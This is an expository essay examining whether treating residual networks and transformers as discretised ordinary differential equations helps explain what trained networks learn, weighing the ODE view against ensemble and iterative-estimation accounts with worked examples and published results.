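# Whether reading residual networks as differential equations makes them interpretable

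## Residual networks, Euler's method and the differential equation between them

A residual network is a neural network in which each layer keeps its input and adds a correction to it. An ordinary differential equation (ODE) is a rule for how fast something changes at each moment. The simplest way to solve an ODE on a computer is to take the current value, add a small correction, and repeat, and a residual network does the same arithmetic from layer to layer. Since 2017 a number of researchers have proposed using this similarity to understand trained networks. In their view, called the ODE view here, depth is time and each layer is one time step, so the mathematics of moving systems (trajectories, stability, attractors) applies to neural networks. Whether that makes a network interpretable, in the sense that a person can work out why it gives the outputs it gives, depends on how much residual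 networks and ODEs have in common beyond the arithmetic.

### The residual block

Residual networks began as a fix for a training problem. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) found that adding layers to a conventional image classifier could make it worse, even on the images it had trained on, so overfitting was not the cause. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a plain 34-layer network misclassified 28.5% of validation images, against 27.9% for an 18-layer one. The deeper network could in principle have copied the shallower one and let its extra layers pass their input through unchanged, but training did not find that solution.

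He and colleagues therefore changed what the layers have to learn. A residual block, usually two or three layers, computes a correction f(x) and outputs x + f(x). To pass its input through unchanged, it only has to push its weights towards zero. With this change the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.0%, and networks of 152 layers became trainable. For a whole stack of blocks, where xₙ is the state that enters block n and θₙ stands for that block's weights, the rule is:

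xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + f(xₙ, θₙ)

In an image classifier, the state is a set of feature maps, which are grids of numbers that show where in the image various patterns occur. The function f is a few convolutions with a nonlinearity between them, the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The 2015 networks depart from the formula by applying one more ReLU after the addition and by changing the size of the state at a few blocks, where the network has to pad or project the input before adding to it. A few months later, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, moved that last ReLU inside f, which makes the formula exact wherever the size stays the same. The state at any depth is then the starting state plus the sum of all the corrections so far.

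The changes of size matter for the ODE view because an ODE's state stays in one space. ResNet-152, the largest of the 2015 networks, has four stages of 3, 8, 36 and 3 blocks. At best it corresponds to four ODEs in sequence with jumps between them, and two of them have only three time steps each.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, fit the formula better. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. Each layer then has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP sublayer, which works on each token separately. Both add their outputs to each token's vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier sublayers, and no nonlinearity acts on the stream itself.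 GPT-3, with 96 layers, makes 192 such additions. Because attention makes a token's next vector depend on other tokens' vectors, the state in the formula has to be the whole set of token vectors for a text.

Several recent models replace plain addition with hyper-connections, though Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who describe these in *GHC*, still call plain addition the backbone of modern language models. A network with hyper-connections keeps several parallel streams, typically up to four. Each sublayer takes a weighted mixture of the streams as its input and adds scaled copies of its output to all of them, and a small matrix can mix the streams between layers. The report on *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a large language model, lists a constrained version of hyper-connections among the model's main changes. If the mixing matrix leaves the streams unchanged, the rule is still "state plus correction",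 with a wider state.

Attention residuals, which *Loopback Transformer* (2026) presents alongside hyper-connections and ordinary addition, depart further from Euler's method. Each block's input is a weighted average of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier blocks, with weights that depend on the content. The next state therefore depends on the history as well as the current state, which an ODE for the current state alone cannot express.

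### Vector fields, flows and Euler's method

An ODE has the form dx/dt = v(x, t). The state x is a point in a space of any number of dimensions, and the vector field v gives the direction and speed of motion at every point and time. A trajectory is the path that x follows from a given starting point. The flow maps every starting point to the position it reaches after a fixed time. On a weather map, the wind arrows are the vector field and the path of one balloon is a trajectory. The flow from noon to one o'clock maps every point where a balloon could be released at noon to that balloon's position at one. For a network, an input's trajectory is the sequence of its hidden states, layer by layer.

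Some models use an ODE directly. *On Neural Differential Equations* (Kidger, 2022) defines a neural ODE as an ODE whose vector field is a neural network. To classify a picture, the model takes the picture as the starting state, solves the ODE up to a fixed time, and applies a linear readout to the result.

Very few ODEs of this kind have solutions we can write down, so a computer has to approximate them. The crudest method that works is forward Euler, which treats the field as constant for a short time, the step size, and moves the state in a straight line for that long. With N equal steps between time 0 and time 1, the step size is 1/N.

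| | Rule for the next state |
|---|---|
| Residual network | xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + f(xₙ, θₙ) |
| Forward Euler with N steps | xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + (1/N) · v(xₙ, n/N) |

Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025), in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, say that residual networks and Euler's method have essentially the same form, and add that the inventors of residual networks did not have ODEs in mind. The visible difference is the factor 1/N. Kidger absorbs this step size into f, which is harmless for any single network because the weights can take up a constant. Doing so is less safe in arguments about what happens as networks get deeper, because Euler's method approaches the true solution only if the corrections shrink as their number grows, and without the factor nothing in the formula makes them shrink.

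The equation dx/dt = −x, starting from x = 1, shows how much the number of steps matters. The state moves towards zero at a speed equal to its distance from zero, and reaches e⁻¹, or about 0.368, at time 1. Euler's method covers the same time in N steps, each of which multiplies the state by 1 − 1/N.

| Steps | Factor per step | Euler's answer at time 1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.368 |
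| 4 | 0.75 | 0.316 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.366 | 0.002 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 cuts the error by a factor of about ten because, for small steps, Euler's error at a fixed time is proportional to the step size. Each row of the table also describes a residual network with f(x) = −x/N in every block. Although all four networks share this formula, the 100-layer network approximates the ODE well, while the one-layer network is useless as an approximation.

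Large steps can also make the computed solution behave in a qualitatively different way from the true one. Ehrhardt and colleagues use the same equation with a general step size h, so that each step multiplies the state by 1 − h. If h is greater than 2, the computed state flips sign at every step and grows without limit, while the true solution decays to zero. Their other example is a frictionless oscillator, whose energy stays constant in the ODE. Euler's method multiplies the energy by 1 + h² at every step, so with h = 0.1 the energy reaches 2.7 times its initial value after 100 steps. A stability theorem that holds for an ODE may therefore not hold for the network that resembles it.

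### Where flows and residual networks differ

Trajectories of an ODE cannot cross if its vector field is continuous in time and Lipschitz in the state, meaning that the field's values at two points differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the points. Kidger notes that neural networks typically meet this condition. Picard's theorem then guarantees that exactly one trajectory passes through each point at each time, so two trajectories that meet are the same trajectory.

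On a line, this means that a point that starts to the left of another stays to its left, since it would have to meet the other to get past. Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019) proved in *Augmented Neural ODEs* that no flow on the line can send −1 to 1 and 1 to −1. When they trained an ODE to make this swap, it sent every input to zero, the compromise with the smallest squared error.

A single residual block can make the swap. With f(x) = −2x, the block outputs x − 2x = −x, so the points 1, 2 and 3 become −1, −2 and −3, in reverse order. This is one Euler step of size 1 along dx/dt = −2x. The equation's true flow over the same interval shrinks every point to about 0.135 of its starting value and keeps the order, but the Euler step is long enough to carry each point past zero. Dupont and colleagues describe residual networks as ODE solutions with large errors, and point out that these errors let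 the networks represent more functions. This complicates understanding a network through its ODE, because what counts as numerical error in solving the ODE may be part of how the network works.

Depth alone does not remove the problem. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, trained two 300-layer residual networks, one to compute x²/2 and the other −x²/2. For positive x, the first function keeps points in order and the second reverses them. The first network's trajectories were smooth and did not intersect, while the second's were jagged and intersected.

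Non-crossing is less restrictive in higher dimensions than on a line, though. In a plane, a half-turn about the origin takes every x to −x without any two points colliding. Massaroli and colleagues (2020), in *Dissecting Neural ODEs*, also point out that when the field changes with time, two paths in the plane may pass through the same place at different times. Some limits remain in any dimension, because a flow can stretch and bend a space but cannot tear it or merge two points. Dupont and colleagues show that a flow in the plane therefore cannot move a disc and a ring around it to opposite sides of a straight line. With one extra dimension, the flow can lift the disc out of the ring. The residual stream of a large language model can have tens of thousands of dimensions, so it is far from obvious that non-crossing prevents such a model from doing anything it needs to do.

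The other difference is in how the rule changes with depth. The vector field of a neural ODE varies smoothly in time, but each block of a residual network has its own weights, and nothing in the formula makes the weights of block 9 resemble those of block 8. Sander and colleagues give an example in which the weights of a network with N blocks alternate between 1 and −1, and each block adds 1/N times the square of its weight. Every block then adds exactly 1/N, so a network that starts from 0 ends at 1, whatever its depth. If an ODE instead moves the weight gradually from 1 to −1 and back, the weight passes through zero between layers, where the ODE adds nothing, and the ODE ends at 1/3. The gap of 2/3 stays the same however many layers the network has.

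Another way to fill the gaps between layers is to interpolate the corrections instead of the weights. In this example, that gives a constant field of 1, and the ODE ends at 1, exactly as the network does. So a residual network does not determine a unique ODE, and whether the network and the ODE agree can depend on which ODE we choose.

This ambiguity disappears when every layer has the same weights (tied weights), because the vector field then does not change with time and both ways of filling the gaps give the same ODE. Looped transformers, which apply one block repeatedly, have tied weights, but standard transformers and image classifiers do not. When layers have separate weights, smoothness has to come from initialisation and training, and theorists have proved that it does under certain conditions.

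### Three claims in one slogan

The claim that a residual network is a discretised ODE can mean several things, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

The formulas for a residual layer and an Euler step look alike, but this is a weak resemblance. Any layer g whose output has the same size as its input can be written as x + (g(x) − x), even in a network without skip connections. The ODE view is informative only if the corrections are small and change gradually with depth, and the formula guarantees neither.

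The closeness claim is that the hidden states of a trained network lie near the solution of an ODE. This depends on the weights, so it can hold for one network and fail for another with the same architecture. Sander and colleagues warn that at a fixed depth the states can be far from the solution. The claim must also restrict which ODEs count. In two or more dimensions, a sufficiently complicated vector field can fit any finite set of state sequences, provided no two share a state at the same layer. A good fit therefore means little unless the field is simple, was fixed in advance, or also predicts the states of new inputs.

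The SIR model of epidemics, which Kidger cites, is an ODE that is easy to understand because each term stands for something. It tracks the susceptible, infected and recovered parts of a population with two constants, one for how infectious the disease is and one for how quickly people recover or die. In a neural ODE, the right-hand side is a neural network. Putting that network in a differential equation does not make its weights any easier to read, so knowing the ODE is not enough to know what the network has learned.

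Neural ODEs thus satisfy the closeness claim by construction, since their output is the solution of an ODE, but they can still be as opaque as any other network. A network that fails the closeness claim can also still be understood, because repeated maps have their own theory of fixed points and stability that doesn't require an ODE. If f(x) = −2.5x in every block, then zero is a fixed point of both the network and the equation dx/dt = −2.5x. The equation draws nearby states towards zero, but the network multiplies them by −1.5 at each layer, which drives them away. Analysing the blocks directly shows this instability, which an analysis of the ODE would miss.

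## The case for reading depth as time

*A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems*, by the mathematician Weinan E (2017), gives four reasons for treating a deep network as a discretised continuous system. Continuous systems are easier to analyse, there are many ways to turn one into a sequence of steps, most models in physics and chemistry already have this form, and applied mathematicians know the subject well. These are reasons to expect a better theory of deep networks, but none concerns what a particular network has learned. An argument for the ODE view can help us understand a network's architecture (why the design works), its training (how it arrives at good weights) or its learned behaviour (why, once trained, it gives a certain output for a certain input). Most early arguments are about architecture and training.

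### One vector field instead of a stack of layers

A residual network with 100 blocks is a chain of 100 functions, each with its own weights. The ODE view treats the blocks as samples of one function, the vector field, at 100 different times. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) built such a model in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* by replacing the six residual blocks of a small handwritten-digit classifier with a single ODE. Their model had a test error of 0.42% with 0.22 million parameters, compared with 0.41% and 0.60 million for the residual network. The parameter count is weaker evidence than it looks, because sharing weights between the six blocks would also reduce it. Chen and colleagues have since thanked a reader for pointing out an unsupported claim about parameter efficiency.

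A single field is attractive because we can ask where it vanishes and which regions flow to the same place, and in two dimensions we can draw it. Chen and colleagues drew such fields for models that turn random noise into samples from a simple two-dimensional dataset. They called the continuous model's transformations "smooth and interpretable" and those of a conventional layered model very unintuitive. But the hidden state of even a small image classifier has thousands of dimensions, so a drawing of its field can only show a projection.

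### Mathematics that comes with the equation

Kaiming He and colleagues had found by experiment that very deep networks train best when the skip connection passes the state on unchanged. Weinan E considered this unsurprising. A skip connection that multiplied the state by 0.9 would leave less than 0.003% of it after 100 blocks, and one that multiplied it by 1.1 would make it almost 14,000 times as large. To avoid both, each block has to stay close to the identity map, as a small Euler step does.

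In *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, first circulated in 2017, Haber and Ruthotto (2019) apply similar reasoning to exploding and vanishing gradients, where training signals blow up or die out as they pass through many layers. They trace both to the dynamics of the underlying ODE and derive conditions on the weights that prevent both problems. They illustrate the dynamics with two-dimensional networks of ten identical layers. One set of weights drives nearby inputs apart, another shrinks all inputs towards the origin until their differences fade, and a third moves them around the origin at constant distances from each other. We can use this analysis to tell which architectures we can train, and it applies whatever the network is learning to recognise.

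Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Finite Layer Neural Networks*, matched several successful architectures with known ODE solvers. They paired FractalNet with a Runge–Kutta method, which evaluates the field more than once per step, and RevNet with forward Euler for two coupled equations. They paired PolyNet with backward Euler, which uses the field at the point where the step ends. In their view, these networks succeed mainly because they approximate dynamical systems efficiently.

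The match between PolyNet and backward Euler is doubtful. A PolyNet block computes x + F(x) + F(F(x)), the first three terms of an infinite series for a backward Euler step. Backward Euler stays stable at large step sizes, and Lu and colleagues say that this explains why PolyNet needs fewer blocks. But cutting the series to three terms removes that stability. On dx/dt = −x with step size h, backward Euler multiplies the state by 1/(1 + h), which is always below 1. The three-term version multiplies it by 1 − h + h², which is above 1 when h is above 1. It therefore becomes unstable at a smaller step size than forward Euler, which is stable up to h = 2.

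Their own design is better evidence. LM-ResNet borrows from linear multi-step solvers and computes each state from the previous two:

xₙ₊₁ = (1 − kₙ)xₙ + kₙxₙ₋₁ + f(xₙ)

Here kₙ is one extra learned number per block. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a 56-layer LM-ResNet had an error of 6.31%, compared with 6.37% for an ordinary residual network with 110 layers and twice the parameters. On ImageNet, a 50-layer LM-ResNet had an error of 23.8%, compared with 23.6% for an ordinary residual network with 101 layers.

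So numerical analysis suggested a better architecture. However, the learned values of kₙ fit the original ODE poorly near the end of the network, where Lu and colleagues found them close to −1. When kₙ = −1, each step equals the previous step plus f(xₙ), so f(xₙ) acts as an acceleration, as in Newton's second law, rather than as the velocity in dx/dt = f(x).

People still make the general argument for borrowing mathematics. In *DeepNets*, an introduction from the Technical University of Munich, Kuntz reasons that Euler's error falls as the steps get smaller, so deeper residual networks are closer to an ODE and we can learn something about them from theorems about ODEs. The theorems Kuntz discusses are also about architectures, since they concern which functions a given design can represent.

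### Classification as moving points apart

A classifier usually ends in a linear readout, which can only divide the final states with flat boundaries. If the classes are tangled in the input, the earlier layers have to untangle them. Weinan E turned this into a statement of the learning problem: choose the vector field so that, after a fixed time, a linear model fits the data. Lu and colleagues describe the trajectories as the lines along which the whole data distribution moves. If ρ(x, t) is the density of data points at place x and time t, it obeys the transport equation

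∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρv) = 0,

because points move but never appear or vanish.

Changes in probability density are much simpler to calculate in continuous time. Chen and colleagues proved that, along a trajectory, the logarithm of the density changes at a rate equal to minus the trace of ∂v/∂x, which is the total rate at which the field stretches space. For dx/dt = −x the trace is −1, so after time 1 the points are e (about 2.7) times as dense, consistent with the distances between them shrinking to 0.368 of their original values. For a discrete layer, the same calculation needs a determinant, and the computing time grows with the cube of the number of dimensions.

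The transport argument is closer to an account of learned behaviour than the others, because it describes the combined effect of all the layers. But any accurate classifier with a linear readout has to separate the classes by the last layer, whether or not it resembles an ODE. The ODE also restricts how the points get there, since distinct points cannot merge and the space must deform continuously.

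Kuntz shows that, because of this restriction, a flow followed by a full-rank linear readout to a single score has no critical points (peaks, valleys or saddles) if the state never has more dimensions than the input. This also explains why a flow in the plane cannot separate a disc from the ring around it, because the score would need a peak inside the disc. A residual block with a large correction escapes this limit too. In one dimension, the correction f(x) = x² − x turns x into x², which has a valley at zero.

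The points' final positions also do not determine the paths they take. Weinan E shows that if the identity can be smoothly deformed into a map through invertible maps, then some time-dependent vector field produces that map. There are usually many such deformations, and the argument does not establish which one training finds.

The form of the field matters as well. Another of E's examples is the one-dimensional equation dx/dt = A(t)g(x), where training sets only A(t). The final map then depends only on the integral of A over time. With g(x) = x, the model can only rescale its input, however many layers it has.

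### Training as a control problem

Control theory deals with steering a system over time, for example by choosing a rocket's thrust at each moment so that it arrives at its target with little fuel spent. Li, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Principle Based Algorithms for Deep Learning*, put the training of a network in this form. The hidden state is the system and the weights θ(t) are the controls. The problem is to choose the weights that minimise

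Σᵢ Φ(xᵢ(T), yᵢ) + ∫₀ᵀ L(θ(t)) dt,

where training example i starts at its input xᵢ(0), moves according to dxᵢ/dt = f(xᵢ, θ(t)) and ends at xᵢ(T). The loss Φ measures how badly the end state matches the correct label yᵢ, and L is a cost on the weights. The same weights have to steer all the examples at once, much as if a harbour master had to bring in a whole fleet by broadcasting one series of rudder commands.

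Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from around 1960, gives three conditions that the best controls must meet:

- Each state xᵢ follows the ODE forwards from its input.
- Each example also has a companion vector pᵢ, which follows a second ODE backwards from the output. At every time, pᵢ points in the direction in which a small push on the state would lower the final loss fastest.
- At every time, the weights make Σᵢ pᵢ·f(xᵢ, θ) − L(θ) as large as possible. In other words, each layer pushes the states as far as it can in the directions that lower the loss, after allowing for the cost of the weights.

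The companion vectors are the gradients that backpropagation computes, with the sign reversed, and Chen and colleagues solve the same backward equation to train their ODE models. The condition on the weights is stronger than what ordinary training aims for, because it requires a global maximum at each layer and not just a point where small changes stop helping. Li and colleagues use this condition to optimise the layers separately once they have computed the states and companion vectors. Their basic algorithm tends to diverge, so they add a penalty to stabilise it, and they say the maximisation step still needs improvement.

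E, Han and Li (2018), in *A Mean-Field Optimal Control Formulation of Deep Learning*, posed the problem for the whole population from which the training examples come. They proved, under suitable assumptions, that each stable solution of Pontryagin's conditions for the population has, with high probability, a solution for the training sample near it, and that the sample solution approaches the population solution as the sample grows. This bears on why networks work on new data, at least for the continuous idealisation they analyse.

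This describes training precisely, but it is less useful for interpreting a trained network. Gradient descent may not find weights that satisfy the maximum condition. Even where the condition holds, we would learn only that a layer moves the states in useful directions, not which features of the input determine those directions.

### Deepening a network by halving its steps

If layers are time steps, placing a copy of each block directly after it and halving all the corrections should give a network twice as deep that does nearly the same thing. Chang, Meng and colleagues (2017) used this idea to shorten training in *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View*. Their networks have three stages. In one series, they began with two blocks per stage, doubled to four after 60 passes through the training data and to eight after 110, and stopped training after 160. Another series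 went from five blocks per stage to twenty. For comparison, they trained the shallowest and deepest networks in each series for all 160 passes, with the same learning-rate schedule. The datasets included CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and STL-10, which has ten classes of larger ones.

| Blocks per stage | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error | STL-10 error | Training time on CIFAR-10 |
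|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 9.75% | 33.34% | 27.78% | 38 min |
| 8 throughout | 7.58% | 28.64% | 25.95% | 114 min |
| 2, then 4, then 8 | 7.10% | 28.71% | 25.98% | 67 min |
| 5 throughout | 7.74% | 29.96% | 26.02% | 76 min |
| 20 throughout | 6.47% | 26.74% | 25.16% | 266 min |
| 5, then 10, then 20 | 6.56% | 26.81% | 24.36% | 154 min |

The saving of about 40% comes mostly from the fact that shallow networks take less computation to train. More relevant to the ODE view, the deepened networks ended up about as accurate as those that were deep from the start, which shows that copied blocks are a good starting point for further training. It is unclear whether the deepened network computes the same function as before, because accuracy dropped at each doubling and then recovered. Chang and colleagues also reset the learning rate to a high value each time, which could have caused the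 drop by itself. Measuring accuracy after the copying but before any more training would show whether the copying itself lowered it.

They also found that the average size of a correction fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of blocks. In networks with 15, 30 and 60 blocks and step sizes of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 respectively, the size of the vector field followed about the same curve over depth. Both results are expected under the ODE view, but size is a single number per layer, and two networks can move their states at the same speed in different directions.

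Small corrections may also explain why deleting a block from a trained residual network usually does little harm, as Veit, Wilber and Belongie found in 2016. Lu and colleagues say that deleting a block only changes the step size, and that deleting a block that shrinks the feature maps does more damage because such blocks are not part of the ODE. Chang and colleagues note that a deletion changes the state at that depth by exactly the missing correction. In a 110-layer network, these corrections were tiny compared with the state, except in the first block of each stage. This explanation requires the corrections to be small but not to vary smoothly with depth, so it also fits other accounts of residual networks. Chang and colleagues note that it agrees with iterative estimation, the view that successive layers refine one estimate of the same features.

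### An early attempt to explain classification

Lagzi (2018), in *Residual networks classify inputs based on their neural transient dynamics*, tried to explain how the layers arrive at a class. The analysis starts from a network with tied weights in which each correction passes through the logistic function, so that its components yᵢ lie between 0 and 1. If depth is time, they obey

dyᵢ/dt = yᵢ(1 − yᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼyⱼ,

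where wᵢⱼ is the weight from neuron j to neuron i. The equation resembles those that ecologists use for predators and prey. Neuron j helps neuron i to grow if the weight between them is positive and suppresses it if the weight is negative. Each neuron can come to rest at 0, at 1, or where its inputs cancel, which gives up to 3ᴺ possible resting states for N neurons, only some of them stable.

Lagzi trained such a network on handwritten digits, with 15 layers of 1,064 neurons, and reached a test error of 1.4%. The corrections were still changing in the first few layers. When Lagzi ran the same weights for 1,000 layers without retraining, the corrections came close to fixed values, although those for the digits 0, 2 and 3 were still drifting slowly. The readout receives the input plus the sum of all corrections, and Lagzi concludes that the class is determined by how the corrections change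 before they settle. For each digit, Lagzi picked out the neuron to which that digit's score was most sensitive. On images of each digit except 8, that digit's neuron had the highest accumulated total of the ten selected.

In a second network, which had separate weights in each layer, the corrections after the fourth layer were the same for every image. Adding the same vector to every state cannot separate classes, so the first four layers must have separated them.

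This analysis aims to explain learned behaviour, and we can say in words what the terms of its equation mean. But the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. In any residual network the final state is the input plus the sum of the corrections, so the sum decides the class by construction. If the classifier is accurate, a neuron with a large weight for a digit will also tend to have a high value on images of that digit. The analysis also doesn't connect the competing neurons to strokes or shapes in the image. The equation has more than a million pairwise weights, and we can know its form without knowing why the network classified a particular 7 as a 7.

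### Predictions for trained networks

The ODE view leads to several predictions we can check in a trained network. Suppose the network has N blocks and each block's correction is 1/N times a smooth vector field.

If depth acts like time, neighbouring blocks should do nearly the same thing. Haber and Ruthotto argue that if one layer rotated the state by 90 degrees while its neighbours left it unchanged, removing that layer would change the output drastically. They add a training penalty on differences between the weights of successive layers, since standard penalties on the size of the weights do not prevent such jumps. Comparing weights can mislead, because reordering the hidden neurons inside a block changes its weights but not its function. A better test is to swap two neighbouring blocks. In a network of N blocks, this should change the output by an amount of order 1/N² if the blocks'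 corrections are only small, and of order 1/N³ if the blocks are also similar. The other predictions depend on this similarity. Sander and colleagues showed that without it, the gap between a network and its ODE need not shrink to zero as depth grows.

On the ODE view, successive corrections should point in almost the same direction, because velocity changes continuously along a trajectory. The angle between one correction and the next should shrink as networks get deeper. States that zigzag from layer to layer would count against this view.

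If depth is time, a deeper network should follow the same path in smaller steps. If we double a network's depth by copying each block and halving the corrections, the output should stay almost the same without retraining. Each further doubling should change the output about half as much as the one before, because the error in Euler's method is proportional to the step size. Comparing networks of different depths trained from separate random weights is a weaker test, since each may learn a different ODE.

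Finally, the vector field v should determine how sensitive the output is to the input. A small change δ in the state x evolves according to dδ/dt = (∂v/∂x)δ. Each block's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input, should therefore be the identity plus a small matrix that varies gradually with depth. By the chain rule, the sensitivity of any layered network is the product of its layers' Jacobians, so the only evidence for the ODE view would be that the added matrices are small and vary gradually.

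## The opposing views: a tool for design, or the wrong picture of the layers

There are two main objections to the claim that the ODE view makes trained networks interpretable. One is that the view is a source of good architectures, training methods and theorems, but none of these reveal what a network has learned. The other is that a different account describes the layers of trained networks better. A critic can hold both.

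### A tool for design

Much recent work takes ideas from the theory of ODEs without claiming that the resulting networks are easier to understand. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IIET*, build a transformer around backward Euler, the solver that Lu and colleagues matched with PolyNet:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + h · v(xₙ₊₁, tₙ₊₁)

The unknown xₙ₊₁ is on both sides, so a computer has to find it by repeated guessing. Each layer of the transformer takes an ordinary residual step as its first guess. It then feeds the guess back through the same weights and recomputes the step three times, adding in the outputs of earlier layers with learned coefficients. With 1.3 billion parameters, the model averaged 62.8% on six language benchmarks, compared with 57.2% for a standard transformer of the same size trained on the same text. Using every layer four times takes nearly four times the computation. After further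 training, a compressed version that ran about as fast as the standard model was about 1.6 points ahead of it on average.

The design can succeed even if its layers do not approximate an ODE. Approximating a backward Euler step with a few iterations, or with a shortened series as PolyNet does, loses the method's stability at large steps. The gain may therefore come from something simpler, such as more computation per parameter.

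Theorems about how well networks handle new data have a similar limit. *On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks* (Huang, Sun and Wu, 2026) bounds the gap between a network's loss on its training examples and its expected loss on new ones. For S training examples the bound shrinks like 1/√S, so four times as many examples halve it. An earlier bound that also covered both residual networks and their ODE limit shrank like 1/S^¼, so halving it took sixteen times as many. The main term of the new bound is the same for the ODE and for residual networks of any depth, provided the network scales its corrections by the step size. But the bound applies to every network whose weights stay within certain limits, so it is the same for a network that recognises cows by their shape and one that recognises them by the grass behind them.

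Stability guarantees are more specific, because they apply to a single prediction. Suppose a classifier's output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, and the winning class leads the runner-up by a margin m. Ehrhardt and colleagues show that no change to the input smaller than m/(2L) can then alter the predicted class. ODE theory helps build networks with a small L. For example, a field that always points downhill on a convex, bowl-shaped surface never moves two points further apart. We learn from the guarantee how much an image can change before its class might change, but not which features determine the class.

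Hamadouche and Hussain (2026), in *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests*, come closer to examining what a network has learned. They use two ideas from control theory to find the directions that matter in each hidden layer. A direction is reachable if the states of real inputs vary along it, and observable if a small push along it changes the output. They then count the directions that pass both tests and train a new network with layers of that size. On CIFAR-10, this cut the number of parameters from 9.97 million to 1.69 million, while accuracy barely changed, from 54.45% to 54.44%. On handwritten digits, a cut from about 401,000 parameters to 106,000 lowered accuracy from 96.60% to 95.45%. These were ordinary fully connected networks, so the method needs a sequence of states but no differential equation. It also counts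 the useful directions but doesn't show what any of them represents.

In all four cases, the critic is right that a useful design or theorem does not explain learned behaviour. But dynamical tools might still provide an explanation. The reachable and observable directions they describe are properties of a particular trained network, and researchers could then study what those directions encode.

### Ensembles of short paths

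The oldest rival description predates most work on the ODE view. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, start by writing out what two residual blocks compute:

x₂ = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₀ + f₁(x₀))

In a residual network with two blocks, data can skip both, pass through only one, or pass through both, which makes four paths. Each additional block doubles the number of paths, so n blocks give 2ⁿ. A conventional network has only one path through its layers.

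Veit and colleagues tested this picture on a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks, trained on CIFAR-10. Deleting any one block made no noticeable difference, except at the blocks that shrink the feature maps, where the effect was modest. Deleting any layer of a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections, reduced its accuracy to chance. They argue that a deletion removes half of the residual network's paths but breaks the only path through VGG. The residual network's error also rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks or swapped more randomly chosen pairs of blocks, the same pattern seen when a committee of classifiers loses members one by one. But deleting ten blocks raised the error from about 6% to about 20%, and deleting twenty severely reduced performance.

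The paths that matter in training are short. More than 95% of the paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks, but the gradient shrinks roughly exponentially with path length. Almost all of the gradient came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. Veit and colleagues then trained a network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks at a time, so that most paths had about this length. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training, not a significant difference. Short paths are also more likely to remain when blocks are removed. By their formula, removing 10 of the 54 blocks leaves about 10% of the paths that use 10 blocks, but only 0.04% of those that use 27.

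*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) offered early support by replacing depth with width. Its 14-layer network, with ten parallel corrections in each block, had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, while two 110-layer residual networks of the same size had errors of 6.37% and 6.61%. This shows that a network can reach that accuracy without great depth, but a deep network may still use the depth it has. In *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, Littwin and Wolf (2016) found that most of the ensemble's weight starts on paths shorter than half the network's depth and moves to longer ones during training.

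A more basic problem is that the paths are not separate classifiers whose outputs add up. Unless f₂ is linear, f₂(x₀ + f₁(x₀)) does not split into one part that depends on x₀ and another that depends on f₁(x₀). A more recent version, ensemble averaging, does not count paths. Instead, many layers are thought to make similar, partly independent corrections whose errors cancel. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) uses this idea to explain why the loss of language models falls roughly in inverse proportion to depth.

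### Repeated estimates of the same features

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) raised another objection to the ensemble account in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. If each block builds a new representation, deleting one should make the next block fail, because its usual input is gone. The ensemble account therefore needs to explain why the members of the ensemble still work after a deletion.

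They answer that the blocks within a stage all work on the same features. The first block makes a rough estimate and later ones improve it, so deleting a block gives the next one a noisier version of its usual input. New levels of representation appear mainly between stages, where the state changes size. They reproduce a visualisation that shows this refinement for one filter in a 50-layer network. Of the nine image patches that activated the filter most in the first block of a stage, three were light sources and six were shiny highlights. Two blocks later, eight of the nine were highlights.

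Greff and colleagues' version of the idea is that the error aₖ − A should average zero over the data, where aₖ is the value of a feature after block k and A is the value it is converging to. When they measured this on 5,000 ImageNet images, the error averaged close to zero in the first three of the network's four stages, and its spread shrank from block to block in every stage. In the last stage, the blocks underestimated the final values.

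However, a zero average is weak evidence that a block preserves a feature. If a feature is positive as often as it is negative, a correction of −2x averages zero but reverses the feature for every image. The shrinking spread is stronger evidence, but it too is partly guaranteed if the stage's last output is used in place of A, because the error must then end at zero.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, give a reason why training would produce refinement. If a block adds a small correction f(x) to the state x, then

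loss after the block ≈ loss before it + f(x) · g,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to x. Training lowers the loss, so it encourages corrections that point against g. In every network they tested on CIFAR-10 the cosine between f(x) and g was negative, and at the last block of a 110-layer network it was about −0.1. The state there has 4,096 dimensions, where a random direction would typically give a cosine of about 0.016 in size, so the alignment is real. But a cosine of −0.1 also means that only 1% of the correction's squared length lies along the gradient, and the argument leaves the other 99% unexplained.

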